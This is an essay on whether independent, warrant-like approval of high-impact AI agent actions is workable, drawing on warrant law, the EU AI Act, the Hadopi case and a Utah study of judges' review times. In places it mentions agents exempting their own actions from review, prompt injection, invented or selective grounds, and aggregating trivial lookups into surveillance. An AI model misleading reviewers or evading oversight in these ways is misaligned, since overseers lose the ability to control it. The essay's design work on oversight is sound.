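# Warrants for AI agents: can an outside officer approve each high-impact action at machine speed?

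## What a warrant is, and what it would mean to require one of an AI agent

A warrant is written permission to carry out a specified intrusive act, such as searching a house or intercepting a person's calls. The people who want to carry out the act must first get the warrant from someone independent of them. In many countries, police forces and intelligence services need a warrant to use their most intrusive powers. An investigator usually has to persuade a senior colleague that the request should go forward, and then a judge or other independent officer, who reads the grounds and may refuse.

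AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records. Some of these actions, such as reading someone's private correspondence or shutting down a machine that other people depend on, resemble the ones that warrants control. In principle, an outside officer could approve each such action in advance, as a magistrate approves a search. It is much less clear whether this could work in practice, because a detective may go weeks between applications, while an agent can issue a new command every few seconds and its owner can run many copies at once.

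### The warrant procedure

Code B of the Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE)* (2023) sets out the steps for police searches in England and Wales. The British government's *Interception of communications code of practice* sets them out for the interception of messages and calls. The two procedures differ in who signs what, but they have the same basic structure.

Before applying for a search warrant, an officer must under Code B take reasonable steps to check that the information is accurate, recent and not malicious, and may not rely on an anonymous source without having sought corroboration. The officer must also find out, as specifically as possible, what the articles sought are and where they are, and whether the police have searched the place before. The written application then names the law the officer relies on, the premises, the object of the search and the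 reasons for it. Writing this down in advance commits the officer to reasons that somebody else can check, and makes it harder to come up with better ones after the search has found something.

An application for interception must also explain why less intrusive means would not be enough, and how far the interception would intrude on the lives of people who are not its target. The applicant must make reasonable efforts to take account of information that weakens the case. This duty matters because the target normally does not know about the request, and nobody in the procedure represents them.

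Internal approval comes next. This is permission from a senior person in the applicant's own organisation. A police officer who wants a search warrant from a magistrate needs signed authority from an inspector or someone more senior, and some terrorism and national security applications need a superintendent. Under the section on *Powers of entry, search and seizure* in a 2018 Act, an officer may likewise apply for a warrant only if he or she is senior or a senior officer has authorised the application. In interception cases, more than one official should scrutinise the application before it leaves the agency. Internal approval removes weak requests with little effort and makes a named senior person answerable for the rest. It is limited because the senior officer works for the same organisation as the applicant and usually wants the same result.

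The Home Office's (2023) report on the Investigatory Powers Act described a range of approval requirements under British law. At the least strict end, the intelligence services could authorise themselves to obtain basic subscriber information. At the strictest end, most interception warrants needed approval from both a government minister and a Judicial Commissioner, an arrangement known as the "double lock". The minister is outside the agency but belongs to the government it serves, so the double lock's independence comes from the commissioner.

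The magistrate, judge or commissioner is the external authoriser, the independent person or body whose permission the applicant must have before acting. An external authoriser can grant the request, refuse it, or grant something narrower, such as one entry to a house when the police asked for several. A magistrate may also question the officer about how accurate an informant has been in the past. An American federal judge may require the officer who swore the supporting statement to appear in person, under Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* (CounselStack). A Judicial Commissioner sees the same application as the minister, can demand further information, and must give written reasons for a refusal.

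A refusal also has to be binding, or an applicant could keep asking until a tired or lenient reader agreed. Police whose application fails may not apply again for the same premises unless they bring additional grounds. In an interception case, the minister may take a refusal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners, but no further. A detective would find repeated applications embarrassing and laborious, whereas software can resubmit a reworded request with almost no effort.

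Once a warrant is issued, the police must act within its terms. The rule of particularity requires the warrant to name the specific place, person, data or act it covers. Police must carry out most searches within three months in England and Wales, and an ordinary US federal search within 14 days (Justia, *Rule 41*). Officers may search only as far as the purpose requires. They must stop when they have found everything the warrant specifies, or when the officer in charge is satisfied that it is not there. If a warrant allows repeat visits, each later entry needs written authority from a police inspector who is not involved in the investigation.

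Finally, the officer in charge records when the search took place, who took part, what they seized, whether they used force and what they damaged. Officers also mark the warrant with the results and return it to the court. Under the American form, U.S. Courts' *Search and Seizure Warrant* (2013), the officer must similarly prepare an inventory and return it promptly to a magistrate judge. A court can then compare what it permitted with what happened. Officers have some incentive to comply, since evidence from a search that broke the code may be open to challenge.

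Getting approval takes time, so in urgent cases the law lets the act go ahead first and has a reviewer examine it within a fixed period. British interception can start without a Judicial Commissioner's approval when, for example, kidnappers are threatening someone's life or a consignment of drugs is about to enter the country. The commissioner must then review the decision within three working days after the day the warrant is issued. A minister must still personally authorise the interception beforehand, so only the outside check is postponed.

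### How an agent acts, and which actions matter

Most current agents are built around a language model. In May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published a guide to adopting them. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guide defines them as systems that reason, plan and carry out actions autonomously by combining language models with external tools.

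The word "tools" here means software functions. A model by itself only produces text, so a surrounding program, often called the host, gives it a list of functions it may use and the details each one needs. To act, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a function that opens a mailbox, followed by the mailbox's address. The host reads the request, runs the function with whatever passwords or keys it holds, and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Some agents work through the screen instead, clicking and typing as a person would. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes an early demonstration in which OpenAI's Operator looked up a recipe and added the ingredients to an online grocery order.

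This design offers a natural place for a warrant. The model's request has no effect in the world until the host executes it, so the host can hold the request until the officer approves or refuses it. Unlike a policeman, who can break down a door without a warrant, an agent cannot open a mailbox by this route if the host withholds the credentials. But an agent with a general-purpose tool such as a command line may be able to reach the same data in many other ways, and the host has to recognise all of them.

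UT Austin's *Authorization Boundaries*, a set of lecture slides for people who build such systems, separates the checks a host can make at this point. In its example, an agent proposes to publish students' grades. Even if the request has the right format and names real students, the host may reject it because the agent has no permission to publish grades, or because the scores or recipients have changed since a person approved them. The last check is the software equivalent of a warrant's particularity, because the approval covers one exact effect and lapses when that effect changes.

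The candidates for a warrant are high-impact actions, meaning those that intrude on someone's data or systems, or that are difficult or impossible to undo. Requiring a warrant for every function call would not be sensible, because most do trivial things such as listing the files in a folder. The Texas slides sort actions similarly. Work that others can see but that is easy to reverse, such as a draft change to a program, requires only a notification. Sending an email or releasing software requires a person to approve that exact action. Deleting data requires approval from two people, or a "break-glass" procedure, which is an emergency override. The Singapore regulator IMDA's governance framework for agents likewise gives "high-stakes or irreversible actions" as examples of points where a human should approve.

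Reversibility alone does not identify every action that belongs on the list, though. Reading a colleague's mail changes nothing in the system, yet it is the sort of act for which the police need a warrant. It belongs on the list because of whom it affects, and it is also irreversible in the sense that nobody can make the reader forget.

Someone other than the agent should draw up that list. The six agencies' guide leaves the choice to system designers, CyberScoop reported. An agent that classified its own actions could wrongly exempt them from review, either by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker takes over the agent's behaviour by hiding instructions in material it reads.

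### Two requests in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to look after its computers. The agent installs updates, resets passwords and responds to alerts, so it has wide access. One morning, while following up a complaint that patient records have leaked, it asks to open an employee's mailbox. One night some weeks later, it detects what looks like an intruder copying data from a server and asks to cut that server off from the network.

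The mailbox request can wait an hour, and probably much longer. The server request loses its value within seconds or minutes, because whatever the intruder copies in that time can't be taken back. Granting it wrongly would also do harm, since doctors may be using that server to look up test results.

The British health service has something close to a warrant procedure for searching mailboxes, with people as the applicants. Under NHS Digital's *Data Retention and Information Management Policy* (2022), the organisation's human resources director or chief executive must first approve any search of a staff mailbox for an investigation. According to NHSmail's *Forensic Discovery Requests*, the requester then fills in a form and attaches proof of that approval. A reviewer in the national health service, outside the hospital, approves the request or rejects it with an explanation. The helpdesk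 that extracts the data receives a ticket only after the reviewer approves. For locum doctors, under NHSmail's *GP Locum Forensic Discovery Process* (2022), a designated Responsible Officer first judges whether the request is "appropriate and proportionate". The national service then gives final approval, and the search follows within ten working days.

This falls short of a warrant in one respect, because the requester receives a full copy of the mailbox, whereas a warrant would specify certain dates or correspondents. NHS Digital also guarantees no return times and takes requests in the order they arrive, without prioritising them. That is tolerable for mailboxes, partly because mail a user has purged remains recoverable for 180 days, but it would be useless for a server under attack.

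### Who would apply, and who would approve

A warrant application needs somebody who answers for its truth, and the hospital's agent cannot do that even though it would write the grounds. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, who imagine AI investigators applying for search warrants, point out that the law imposes duties on persons, that agents are not persons, and that nobody can meaningfully punish an agent. They propose making agents "legal actors" with duties but not necessarily rights. Until some legislature does so, the sensible reading is that the applicant is the agent together with the organisation that runs it. The agent supplies the grounds, and the hospital is responsible for them.

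Other parties complicate this, because one company may have trained the model, another may have built the product around it, and an employee may have typed the instruction that started the agent. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* defines these human parties, and IMDA warns that the number of actors involved can diffuse accountability. For a warrant, the hospital is still the best candidate, since it chose to give the agent access to its systems and can take that access away.

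Requiring written grounds would also do less to discourage frivolous applications from an agent than from the police. A police application takes hours to prepare, while an agent can produce a fluent justification for almost anything in seconds. An authoriser would therefore want the underlying material, such as the complaint itself or the raw network alerts, from a source the agent cannot edit.

The human resources director would give internal approval for the mailbox, as now, and the security manager on duty would give it for the server. The hospital might also use an automatic approver, which is software (often another AI model) that allows or blocks an action without asking a person. If the hospital runs the approver and sets its rules, that approval is internal too.

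Many agents already show a permission prompt, a message in which the user can allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. This is not a warrant, because the user gave the agent the task, wants it finished and generally works for the organisation that benefits. A technician who clicks "allow" on the hospital's agent is like a detective deciding to go ahead with a search. If the technician's manager clicks instead, that is internal approval. Neither the technician nor the manager is an external authoriser, however carefully they read the message.

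The same goes for much official advice about keeping a human in charge. According to CyberScoop, the six-agency guide calls for a human to sign off on high-impact actions. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), refers to "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". Under either wording, a hospital's own IT manager could give the approval.

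An external authoriser for the hospital would have to be someone the hospital can neither employ nor replace, and who can refuse requests without being penalised. The national reviewer of mailbox requests roughly fits. A regulator might also work, as might a duty office that serves many hospitals around the clock, or a court for the most serious cases. A security firm under contract to the hospital is more doubtful, because it may lose the contract if it refuses too often. Software from an outside supplier could also serve, but its independence would depend on who sets its rules and whether the agent can mislead it.

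The later steps carry over more easily. The authoriser could issue a permission, often a signed digital token, limited to named actions, amounts, targets and times. For example, it might allow an agent to read messages from March in one mailbox for two hours. The host would refuse any action outside those limits, whereas keeping a police search within its warrant depends largely on the officers' restraint. The report back could come from the host's log within moments of the action.

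### Delay and number

The procedure could fail in two different ways, which arguments about it often confuse. One concerns latency, the total delay between a request and the decision on it. Latency includes the time the request waits in a queue and the review time, which is the time the reviewer spends on it. If the authoriser needs twenty minutes to decide on the server request, the permission arrives too late, even if the hospital makes only one such request in a year.

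The other problem is volume. A reviewer with all morning can easily handle a single mailbox request. But if agents in several hundred hospitals each send dozens a day, the reviewer cannot read them all, even if each request can wait an hour. A faster connection or a night shift helps with the server but does little for the mailboxes. Those require more reviewers, fewer actions that need approval, or permissions that each cover more.

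The two problems make each other worse. When requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the queue grows and requests wait longer. The Home Office noted a small version of this in the double lock, where routine warrants can pile up when a minister is travelling or campaigning. Reviewers can also keep the queue short by reading less. People who must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless, become less attentive, which is known as approval fatigue. They would still follow the procedure, but with less scrutiny of each request.

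An urgent procedure seems to suit the server. The agent disconnects it at once, and a reviewer decides within the hour whether to reconnect it. This works because the server can be reconnected, though the interruption may do some harm in the meantime. The procedure would work badly for the mailbox, because a later refusal cannot undo the reading, but that request can wait for an answer. In the hospital's case, the urgent action happens to be the reversible one. Wiping an infected machine before the infection spreads would be both urgent and irreversible.

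## What the law asks of the person who approves

An outside officer's permission is worth more than the hospital IT manager's only if it meets certain conditions. Courts and legislatures have been working out those conditions for police and intelligence officers since the eighteenth century, often by rejecting approvals already given. They wrote their rules for human applicants, so the reasons behind the rules are a better guide than the rules themselves to what might apply to software.

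### Why the approver has to be an outsider

In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), officers smelled burning opium outside a hotel room. They went in without a warrant and without knowing who was there, arrested the only occupant, and found opium and smoking equipment. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction, even though the search proved the officers right and the smell might well have persuaded a magistrate to issue a warrant.

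American courts have repeated Justice Robert Jackson's reason ever since, as the Supreme Court did in *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964, text on Justia). Jackson wrote that police may draw the usual inferences from evidence, but a "neutral and detached magistrate" has to decide whether those inferences justify a search, not an officer engaged in "the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime." Even an honest officer chasing a suspect wants the evidence to be sufficient, and is likely to find that it is.

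The government's only excuse for skipping the warrant was the inconvenience and short delay of preparing papers and finding a magistrate. Jackson found this unconvincing because nobody was fleeing and no evidence was about to disappear except the fumes. A company's complaint that approval slowed its agent down would presumably fail for the same reason in the mailbox example, but it would be stronger in the example of the server under attack.

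Later Supreme Court cases addressed who counts as neutral. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Court let municipal clerks who were not lawyers issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances, because they were independent of the police and able to judge whether the grounds were sufficient. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), it held that a justice of the peace was not neutral because he earned five dollars for each warrant he issued and nothing for each one he refused. In *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), it found that a town justice had become part of the search party when he joined the search of an adult bookshop and added items to the warrant as the police found them. So an authoriser for agents would not need a law degree, but would need to understand what the agent proposes to do. A firm that charged hospitals for each action it approved would not be neutral, for the same reason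 as the Georgia justice.

A California court, in a judgment excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, observed that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution does not expressly require a magistrate's signature. The amendment's main purpose is to have a neutral person decide whether the evidence is sufficient and reliable. By that reasoning, a valid digital signature on an agent's permission proves little if nobody considered the grounds before the system signed it.

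### Why the permission has to be specific

The Fourth Amendment also contains the rule of particularity, which was a reaction against general warrants. These stated a purpose and left the rest to whoever carried them. In 1763 the British minister Lord Halifax ordered a search for the writers, printers and publishers of a newspaper that had attacked a speech by the king. He named none of them, and his messengers arrested 49 people. Two years later, in *Entick v Carrington*, an English court held that a minister had no power to order all of a writer's papers seized. In the American colonies, customs officers held writs of assistance, which let them search any house they chose for smuggled goods.

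Under such a warrant, no independent person had considered whether there was good reason to search a particular house before the officers arrived. An agent permitted to open "whatever mailboxes the investigation requires" is in much the same position as Halifax's messengers.

Particularity also adds to magistrates' workload, because the more narrowly each permission has to be drawn, the more of them applicants need. Much of the volume problem with agents comes from this rule. Anyone who wants to reduce the number of requests by broadening the permissions has to say how broad they can be before they become general warrants.

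### Two approvals, and what the second one tests

The US federal wiretap statute of 1968 requires two approvals. The Attorney General, or one of a short list of senior Justice Department officials, must first authorise the application. It then goes to a federal judge with a sworn statement of the facts. The judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing one of the crimes listed in the statute, and that tapping the particular line will pick up conversations about it. The judge must also find that ordinary methods have failed, look unlikely to work or are too dangerous. An order lasts at most 30 days unless the judge extends it.

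A judge's order does not make up for a first decision made by the wrong official. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Attorney General's executive assistant approved a wiretap application, although the statute gave him no power to do so, and a judge granted the order. The Supreme Court suppressed the evidence because Congress had wanted a senior and politically accountable official to decide that the wiretap was worth seeking. Judges refuse very few of these applications, possibly in part because weak ones do not reach them.

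Under Britain's double lock, the second reviewer starts from somebody else's decision. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has a minister make the first decision on interception, but a chief constable can make it for hacking into a suspect's devices. A Judicial Commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office, then reviews that person's conclusions that the measure is necessary and proportionate. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, under which a court asks whether an official acted lawfully and reasonably. Critics of the bill objected that this might confine commissioners to checking whether the minister had followed the right process. Parliament responded by requiring commissioners to take enough care to satisfy the Act's general duties on privacy, which suggests a closer review.

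An American-style reviewer of an agent's action needs the underlying facts and enough time to form a view of them. A British-style reviewer could work faster, but only if the first approver left reasons to assess. If the hospital's internal approver were automatic and returned only "allow" and a score, a commissioner would have no reasons to review and would have to start again from the facts.

### When the act may come first

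All these systems have an urgent procedure, as does the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that governs, among other things, police use of live facial recognition. The time limits differ considerably, and so does what must happen before they expire.

| Rule | When police or officials may act first | Time limit | If the reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretap statute | Immediate danger of death or serious injury, or certain conspiracies | Apply to a judge within 48 hours | Interception ends, and courts treat the recordings as unlawful |
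| US foreign intelligence surveillance | The Attorney General finds that an emergency exists | Apply to the court within seven days | Surveillance ends, and the government generally may not use the results |
| UK interception | The minister considers the need urgent | Commissioner decides within three working days after the day of issue | The warrant lapses, and the commissioner may order destruction of the material |
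| EU live facial recognition | Police cannot obtain authorisation in time | Request authorisation within 24 hours | Police stop at once and delete all data and results |

The British limit applies to the reviewer's decision, while the other three are deadlines for requesting approval. That makes little difference to a single wiretap, but an agent that acted every five seconds could take more than 17,000 actions before the shortest of these deadlines expired. An urgent procedure for agents would therefore need to limit both how long an agent may act before review and how much it may do in that time.

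The definition of urgency causes more trouble than the deadlines. Under the European Commission's *Recital 35*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, a case is urgent when getting authorisation first is "effectively and objectively impossible". Whether it is impossible depends partly on how quickly the authoriser answers. If a duty office takes twenty minutes, every request that loses its value within twenty minutes is urgent. For an agent defending a network, that could be most requests, and the exception would become the normal procedure even if no one abused it.

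### Each use of live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of faces in near real time. Article 5 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, allows police to use it in public places for only three purposes: searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack; and looking for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

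Even then, Article 5(3) requires prior authorisation for "each use" from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. Police must submit a reasoned request, which the court or authority may grant only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate and stays within strict limits of time, place and people. Beforehand, police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in urgent cases they can register it later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the rights assessment and the authorisation as a deliberate "double assessment". This resembles the two-stage designs, except that the first stage is a document and does not require a senior officer's consent.

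This is probably the closest that existing law comes to a warrant for a machine's actions. The authority has to fix the period, the area and the people concerned, so the "use" it approves must be a deployment, such as a search for one suspect around one station over one weekend. During that weekend the software may compare many thousands of faces without a judge looking at any of the comparisons. However, police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output, and the Future of Privacy Forum explains that two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

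A hospital could copy this arrangement. An authoriser would approve an operation with set limits, the agent would take the small steps within it at its own speed, and people would check again before any step with serious consequences. This would work less well if the small steps were themselves harmful, such as deleting files. Comparing a passer-by's face with a list is also an intrusion, but the system can discard a face that does not match.

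The ban and its exceptions have applied since 2 February 2025, as Eunews reported, but the exceptions are available only in member states that have passed a law to use them. Sweden's law requires police to get a court's permission. According to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*, they may start without it if, for example, a person is dangerous or may leave the country, provided they apply within 24 hours. Those grounds look broader than the AI Act's standard of impossibility, because a court could well have time to rule on someone who may leave next week. Gräsberg (2026), in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, reported in August that the system would be in use in Malmö that autumn. Italy began live use around the start of October, according to McConvey (2026) in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. In Hungary, the campaign group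 EDRi argues in *Legal analysis*, about surveillance laws passed in 2025, that the police have ignored the ban altogether, but this is disputed.

There seem to be no public figures yet on how many uses courts have authorised or refused. Some should appear in time, because national authorities must report the number of decisions and their results to the European Commission every year, and the Commission must publish its own annual reports. Until then, Article 5(3) is evidence of what legislators thought workable for rare and serious cases, but not of how well the procedure works when there are many requests.

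### A reviewer faced with 800,000 notices a year

A French anti-piracy scheme raised the question of volume. Agents of copyright holders collected IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, from file-sharing networks and sent them, with the names of the files, to a public authority then called Hadopi. Hadopi asked internet providers for the subscribers' names and contact details. It sent a subscriber a warning the first time and another if the connection was detected again within six months. After a third detection within a year of the second warning, Hadopi could send a letter about possible prosecution and refer the case to prosecutors. It had sent more than 12.7 million warnings since 2009, including 827,791 in 2019, or nearly 2,300 a day that year.

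Four digital rights groups objected, among other things, that no judge or independent body approved Hadopi's access to the names. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, feared that prior review at this volume would make it impossible to send the warnings. It asked the EU's highest court whether EU law required such a review and, if so, whether software could do it, perhaps supervised by a unit inside Hadopi.

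The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 30 April 2024 in *La Quadrature du Net e.a.* (Case C-470/21). It began with the conditions set in its earlier cases. A reviewer must have the powers and independence to strike a fair balance between an investigation and the privacy of the people it affects. The reviewer must be a third party to the authority requesting the data and take no part in the investigation. Review must come before access, except in justified emergencies, because a later check cannot prevent access that goes too far.

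The Court then held that these conditions apply only to serious intrusions. Finding out who holds an IP address is not normally serious, provided internet providers keep names, addresses and traffic records strictly apart so nobody can combine them into a profile. Hadopi therefore needed no outside approval for the first two warnings.

The intrusion grew each time Hadopi linked a subscriber's name to the title of another work. One title reveals little, but several might reveal someone's sexual or religious interests, for example. The Court therefore required a court or independent body to give permission before Hadopi made the third link. It also told France to organise the system so that this link could not happen automatically. A host that holds an agent's request until an answer arrives provides the same kind of safeguard. The Court acknowledged that reviewing only this step helped to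 keep the procedure practicable, given the mass of requests at the earlier ones.

*La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) held that the review "cannot be entirely automated". France had argued that software could do all of it, because the task was just to check that each file contained the required information. The Court reasoned that a human being must weigh the investigation against the subscriber's rights, especially when large-scale automatic processing itself puts privacy at risk. Software may verify some of the details, but people must check as well. The Court added that an independent body should regularly audit the whole system, partly because automated processing produces false positives.

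The Court treated high volume as a reason to choose more carefully which step to review and to keep a person at that step, even though the usual argument for automatic approval is that people cannot keep up. It offered less support for its claim that only a human can weigh the interests. The software France had in mind checked whether a form was complete, whereas a current language model can produce a reasoned comparison of the interests on each side. Nobody has tested whether the judges would treat such a model differently, but they wrote that a prior review could in no case be fully automated, which leaves little room for an exception.

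Privacy critics have also objected to the ruling. In *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), La Quadrature du Net complained that the judges had weakened their own case law and allowed mass automated access for petty purposes. The complaint has some force. The scheme became practical because most of the intrusions no longer needed approval, which is acceptable only if one agrees that they are minor. An operator of AI agents could use the same method to classify nearly every action as minor.

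The French scheme still failed to comply. On 30 April 2026, in *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2026), the Conseil d'État ordered the government to repeal the offending parts of the decree behind the scheme. Hadopi's successor, Arcom, is an independent authority, but it could not give itself approval to link a name to works for a third time. It needed permission from a court or from a body independent of Arcom. The judges refused the culture minister's request for twelve months to fix this. According to the court's summary, *Protecting copyright from piracy*, Arcom may meanwhile keep linking names to works for the first two warnings only.

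C-470/21 concerns public authorities and communications data, so it does not bind a hospital that runs an agent on its own computers. But it suggests how to choose which of the agent's actions to review. Suppose the agent looks up when an employee logged in, then which doors the employee's badge opened, and then which printers the employee used. Each lookup may be trivial, but together they record the employee's day. A list of forbidden commands would not catch this pattern, so the host would have to track how much the agent had learned about each person and stop it at some threshold.

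### When software writes the grounds

The person a warrant protects normally has no say in the application, and the law partly makes up for that by penalizing lies. An American application must be supported by "Oath or affirmation", and lying under oath can be prosecuted as perjury. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can also challenge the warrant afterwards. If an officer lied or was reckless about the truth, the judge removes the false statements and asks whether the rest would have justified the search. If not, the prosecution cannot use the evidence.

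An officer who swears to a conclusion must also give the magistrate facts to support it. In *Aguilar*, two Houston police officers swore that they had reliable information from a credible person that there were drugs in a house. The Supreme Court found this insufficient because the magistrate had no facts from which to judge the informant. The Court later relaxed its rules on informants, but a bare conclusion is still not enough. An agent's claim of "strong indicators of data theft" would also be insufficient unless the agent listed the indicators.

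Nobody can prosecute software for perjury, so the oath needs a substitute. The simplest is a person who adopts the agent's statement as their own. The hospital's security manager could certify that the grounds are true, and face dismissal or prosecution if they are not. This would work well for the mailbox request but not for dozens of requests a day, because the manager could certify them honestly only by checking them, which might take as long as the outside review. In practice, the manager would probably sign without reading and take the blame for any false statements.

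The law could put the sanction on the organisation instead. The test in *Franks* depends on what the officer knew, and it is hard to see how a court would establish what a language model knew. A court could more easily determine whether the hospital had tested its agent for invented grounds, and whether it kept using the agent after finding some. A stricter rule would apply regardless of fault. Any false statement that affected the decision would void the permission, oblige the hospital to delete what the agent had obtained, and suspend the agent's right to apply. Such sanctions might deter an organisation because it has money and access to lose. They would do so by encouraging better testing and purchasing, but would not ensure that a particular application was true.

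Checking is the more promising substitute, and it is easier with an agent's claims than with a detective's. A magistrate cannot replay a conversation between an officer and an informant, but if the host supplies the original records with the agent's request, ordinary software can confirm that every quotation and time matches. The human reviewer must then judge the inference drawn from those records and consider what the agent left out. Omissions are much harder to detect, since a statement can match the records in every line and still leave out the entry showing that the "intruder" was a scheduled backup. To find them, the reviewer, or a second system with no stake in the task, would need access to the surrounding records as well as those the agent selected.

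Neither an oath nor a log would help if an attacker had planted the evidence. An agent might accurately report a complaint that someone forged to get a rival's mailbox opened. The agent could seek corroboration, as British police must for anonymous tips, from a second source where the same attacker could not have planted evidence.

American wiretap law also requires the judge, in most cases, to make sure the people named in the order are notified within 90 days after the interception ends. They then have a motive and a chance to find out whether the grounds for the order were false. The hospital could easily copy this safeguard by sending the employee a notice after the mailbox search, with the agent's reasons attached.

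The server request fits this scheme less well. Cutting off a server does not intrude on anyone's privacy, and a sworn statement is of little use to the hospital or to the patients who might suffer. They need a reviewer who knows whether doctors are using the server. Approval for this kind of action is more like a second signature on a dangerous medical order than like a warrant, and the reviewer's technical competence may matter more than independence.

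### What current rules on agents ask for

Official guidance on agents borrows parts of this tradition, mostly approval in advance. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit beforehand what an agent can reach, so that human approval is only one of several protections. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable before. This warning is a sensible addition to the legal conditions, since a magistrate can be independent of the police and still trust a computer's output too much. However, the framework is voluntary and has no equivalent of an oath or the loss of evidence. The guide from the six cyber agencies is also advisory.

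Article 14 of the AI Act is binding law, but it requires oversight of a system, not prior approval of each action. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their output and stop them. The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by purpose, such as hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement, so an agent that resets passwords and isolates servers may fall outside Article 14 even if it could do serious damage. If an agent is covered, its overseer can be an employee of the organisation that uses it, and a working stop button may be enough, whereas a warrant would require a decision before the agent acts.

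Most of these duties also will not apply for some time. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them for many high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for systems that are high-risk because of their use is 2 December 2027. The delay does not affect Article 5(3), because the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

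Article 14 is strictest about facial recognition and similar systems, requiring two people to separately confirm each match. This roughly doubles the human work per match. The drafters evidently expected this to be a burden, because the same article lets EU or national law drop the second person in policing and border control where the requirement would be disproportionate.

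## Court and commissioner records of approval in large numbers

Under the legal rules, an outsider is supposed to read and consider each application before signing it. Few records exist to show whether judges and officials do this when applications arrive in large numbers. Utah has unusually detailed ones, and Britain publishes annual figures for an office that decides about 300,000 requests a year.

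### Three minutes per warrant in Utah

Police in Utah apply for nearly all their search warrants through an electronic system. An officer chooses a template, fills in the facts and the items sought, and submits it as an affidavit, or sworn statement. The judge on call is notified by email or text message, logs on and opens the document. The judge then denies the request with a reason or approves it, and on approval the system produces a warrant with most of the fields filled in. Judges work on-call shifts of a week to a month, when they also handle arrest warrants, bail and other urgent matters.

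In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analysed 33,465 warrant applications that 119 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when the officer submitted each affidavit, when the judge first opened it and when the judge decided. The opening time let the researchers separate review time from the wait before it. Most court records lack that time and show only the total from submission to decision, so a judge who took two hours to answer may have spent nearly all of that time on other things.

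The median review took three minutes and three seconds. The median for approvals was two minutes and fifty seconds, and one approval in ten came within 57 seconds of the judge opening the document. These figures are upper limits because they include the time needed to issue the warrant and any interruptions, such as phone calls.

To judge whether three minutes was enough, the researchers counted the words in the approved affidavits. The median was 979 words, about four double-spaced pages. An average adult, reading non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, would need just over four minutes to read that many. Judges probably read legal documents faster than that, but many approvals were too quick even for someone reading at 650 words a minute. De Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had skimmed or not fully read at least half of the approved affidavits.

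Longer affidavits also got hardly any more review time. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers found a link only after allowing for the judge, the district and the type of case, and it was small. Every ten extra words added about one second, a rate of about 600 words a minute, which is closer to scanning than to reading.

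Every affidavit contains standard wording and a passage on the officer's training and experience, which a judge who has seen them many times can reasonably skip. When the researchers used software to pick out only the facts of each case, the median length fell to 465 words, which can be read in two minutes. A typical review therefore left time to read the facts once and think about them briefly. But if judges were reading the facts and skipping the rest, affidavits with more facts should have taken longer, and review time correlated no more strongly with the length of the facts than with the length of the whole affidavit.

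Judges and academics who saw the early results suggested other innocent explanations, and the researchers tested several. Requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood are formulaic, and judges approved them in a median of just under two minutes. Leaving them out raised the median for the remaining approvals only to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Leaving out resubmitted applications, where a judge might need to check only one correction, added two seconds to the median for all reviews. Leaving out affidavits that closely resembled others slightly shortened the median approval time.

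The software does not seem to explain the short review times. In a 1985 study summarised by de Figueiredo and colleagues, Richard Van Duizend and others observed 84 in-person warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds. The sample was small, and the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. Still, judges who met an officer in person, with a researcher watching, were at least as quick as judges who reviewed applications on a screen.

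Judges approved 90% of first submissions and denied 6%, and officers withdrew the other 4%. The study's headline figures exclude withdrawals. By that count, judges approved 93% the first time and 98% in the end, because officers corrected and resubmitted most of the failed applications. Officers submitted one application seventeen times, whereas police in England and Wales would have needed additional grounds for each new attempt.

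### What the quick approvals missed

Speed and approval rates cannot show whether judges made mistakes, so the researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. They had expected most to be sound, and reported several with very thin grounds. In one case, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat, and a judge allowed them to take DNA from two suspects although the officers had not explained in the affidavit what the DNA was for. In another, the evidence concerned one internet subscriber, but the warrant covered everybody living in the house.

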